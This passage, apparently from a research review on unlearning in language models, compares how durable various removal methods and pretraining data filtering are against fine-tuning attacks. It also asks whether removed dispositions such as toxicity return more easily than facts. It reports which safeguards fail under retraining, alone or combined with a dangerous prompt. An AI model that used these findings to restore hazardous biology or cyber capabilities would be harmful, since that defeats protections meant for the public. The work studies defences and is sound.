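Siddiqui and colleagues found that the methods that best resisted relearning in image classifiers also left them least accurate on new photographs. The loss of accuracy may be much larger in language models, since weight divergence regularization did far more damage to distant subjects than RMU in the experiment by Wybitul and colleagues.

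By contrast, some of the forgetting produced by CIR, the method that removes common components from its updates, survived retraining. Sondej and Yang ran unlearning 50 times and retrained the model after each run. They noted how low the WMDP score had fallen by the time the loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%. Retraining never pushed the score back above that level, but it usually reversed the forgetting that came later, once the model had begun to suffer general damage. If the score had fallen to 40% at the 0.1% mark and later to 30%, for example, retraining might bring it back to 40% but not higher.

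They attribute this to what the update damages. An update that breaks the model's general concept of a virus also makes it worse at answering a question about a dangerous virus. But harmless biology texts use the same concept, so almost any training on biology repairs it and brings back the dangerous answer. If an update affects only the dangerous fact, there is nothing for training on harmless texts to repair. This explanation fits an earlier result by Deeb and Roger (2024), who let the retain loss rise by 5% and found that almost none of the forgetting lasted.

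Sondej and Yang found the 0.1% limit by trial and error. It was the highest limit at which the pattern held, so it may be different for other models and subjects.

Sondej and Yang's results after retraining are still encouraging. In a search for good settings, with no retain set and a 0.5% limit on damage, a model treated with the loss from Circuit Breakers and then retrained scored 57.2% on cybersecurity questions, where guessing gives 25%. Adding CIR lowered the score to 43.7%, and replacing the loss with their own lowered it further to 37.4%. In the main test, with a stricter limit of 0.1% and again no retain set, models treated with CIR scored 51% in biology and 41% in cybersecurity after retraining. Also training on a retain set improved these results, and Sondej and Yang describe the resistance in biology as close to ideal. Allowing CIR instead to do ten times as much damage hardly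 improved the scores after retraining.

SSIUU fits this pattern too. It had the least relearning in Llama 3.2 3B and kept more of the facts it was meant to keep than the other methods did.

So durable removal does not always require more collateral loss. Weight divergence regularization causes a lot of it because it moves weights without regard to what they do. A large change in the weights may be a good sign of thorough removal in methods like that one, but not every method needs it. CIR and SSIUU both act on what supports the unwanted answer and try to leave the rest alone. However, both were tested on lists of separate facts, and selective removal is easiest when someone can write such a list.

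### Knowledge the model never learnt

Filtering the training data avoids the problem of hidden knowledge. To the extent that the filter is accurate, the model never learns the subject and would have to learn it from scratch.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, then tried to teach the filtered models the material missing from their training data. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. The filtered models outperformed the safeguards of this kind that were tested by more than a factor of ten, including Circuit Breakers, alone and combined with training under deliberately disturbed activations.

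Three hundred million tokens is a lot for fine-tuning but little compared with pretraining. If the documents that the strictest filter removed from the main training text were of average length, they contained roughly 42 billion tokens, so the retraining used less than 1% of that amount. The comparison is rough because most of the removed text was probably harmless. Still, the experiment shows only that teaching the model this material takes a lot of fine-tuning, not that it is impossible.

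The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, because the search for suspicious terms cleared most documents and only the rest needed a closer look. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities, but this doesn't show whether related ones declined. Their list of terms included words such as "pathogen", and they chose to remove too much rather than too little, so a model trained this way may well know less introductory virology.

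A filtered model can still use dangerous information in its prompt, though unlearning can partly prevent this. O'Brien and colleagues found that adding Circuit Breakers helped, but none of the defences they tried held when an attacker combined retraining with such a prompt.

SGTM, the method that confines a subject to a removable part of the network, falls between filtering and unlearning. Shilov and colleagues reported that after they deleted the biology part, the model took seven times as many fine-tuning steps to regain normal performance on biology as a model treated with RMU. Neither SGTM nor filtering can be applied to models that have already been trained.

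The available results give a fairly clear ranking of the approaches, though the tests differ too much for an exact comparison. Material removed with RMU, Circuit Breakers or gradient ascent comes back quickly. CIR and SSIUU keep small sets of facts from returning for longer. Filtering has withstood the most retraining, and removal with SGTM clearly lasts longer than removal with RMU.

### Whether a disposition returns more readily than a fact

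Direct comparisons between removed facts and removed dispositions are hard to find, but there is good reason to expect dispositions to return more easily, because they contain much less specific information. If a model has truly lost the four-digit code of a safe, training on other codes won't bring it back, and a guess has a one in 10,000 chance of being right. A model that has lost the tendency to write threats but can still recognise them already represents what a threat looks like, so further training only has to make it more likely to write one.

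If that is right, a model that can still recognise cruelty retains most of what it needs to be cruel again. Removing that ability too would make the change more durable, but it would leave the model worse at protecting people from cruelty.

Some evidence supports this. Sondej and Yang note that even harmless fine-tuning can bring back behaviour that safety training had suppressed. Harmful answers also returned when Ko and colleagues repaired an unlearned model, but this is weaker evidence because those answers involved both knowledge and a willingness to share it. Filtering also seems to work less well for toxicity than for scientific knowledge.

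In a more hopeful result, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues found that REPO's reduction in toxicity was harder to undo than DPO's. This suggests that dispositions, like facts, are harder to restore when a method changes the model more deeply. But REPO's deeper changes also make it more likely to impair recognition.

SLUNG might avoid the conflict, because it lets a model read abuse without training it to write any. Its advantage persisted after harmless fine-tuning, but Wang and colleagues did not try to teach the model to be abusive, so we don't know how quickly it would have learnt. A fair test would give the same abusive training to a SLUNG model and to one that had never read the abuse. If the SLUNG model learnt to write abuse much faster, that would be evidence that being able to recognise malice helps a model learn to produce it.
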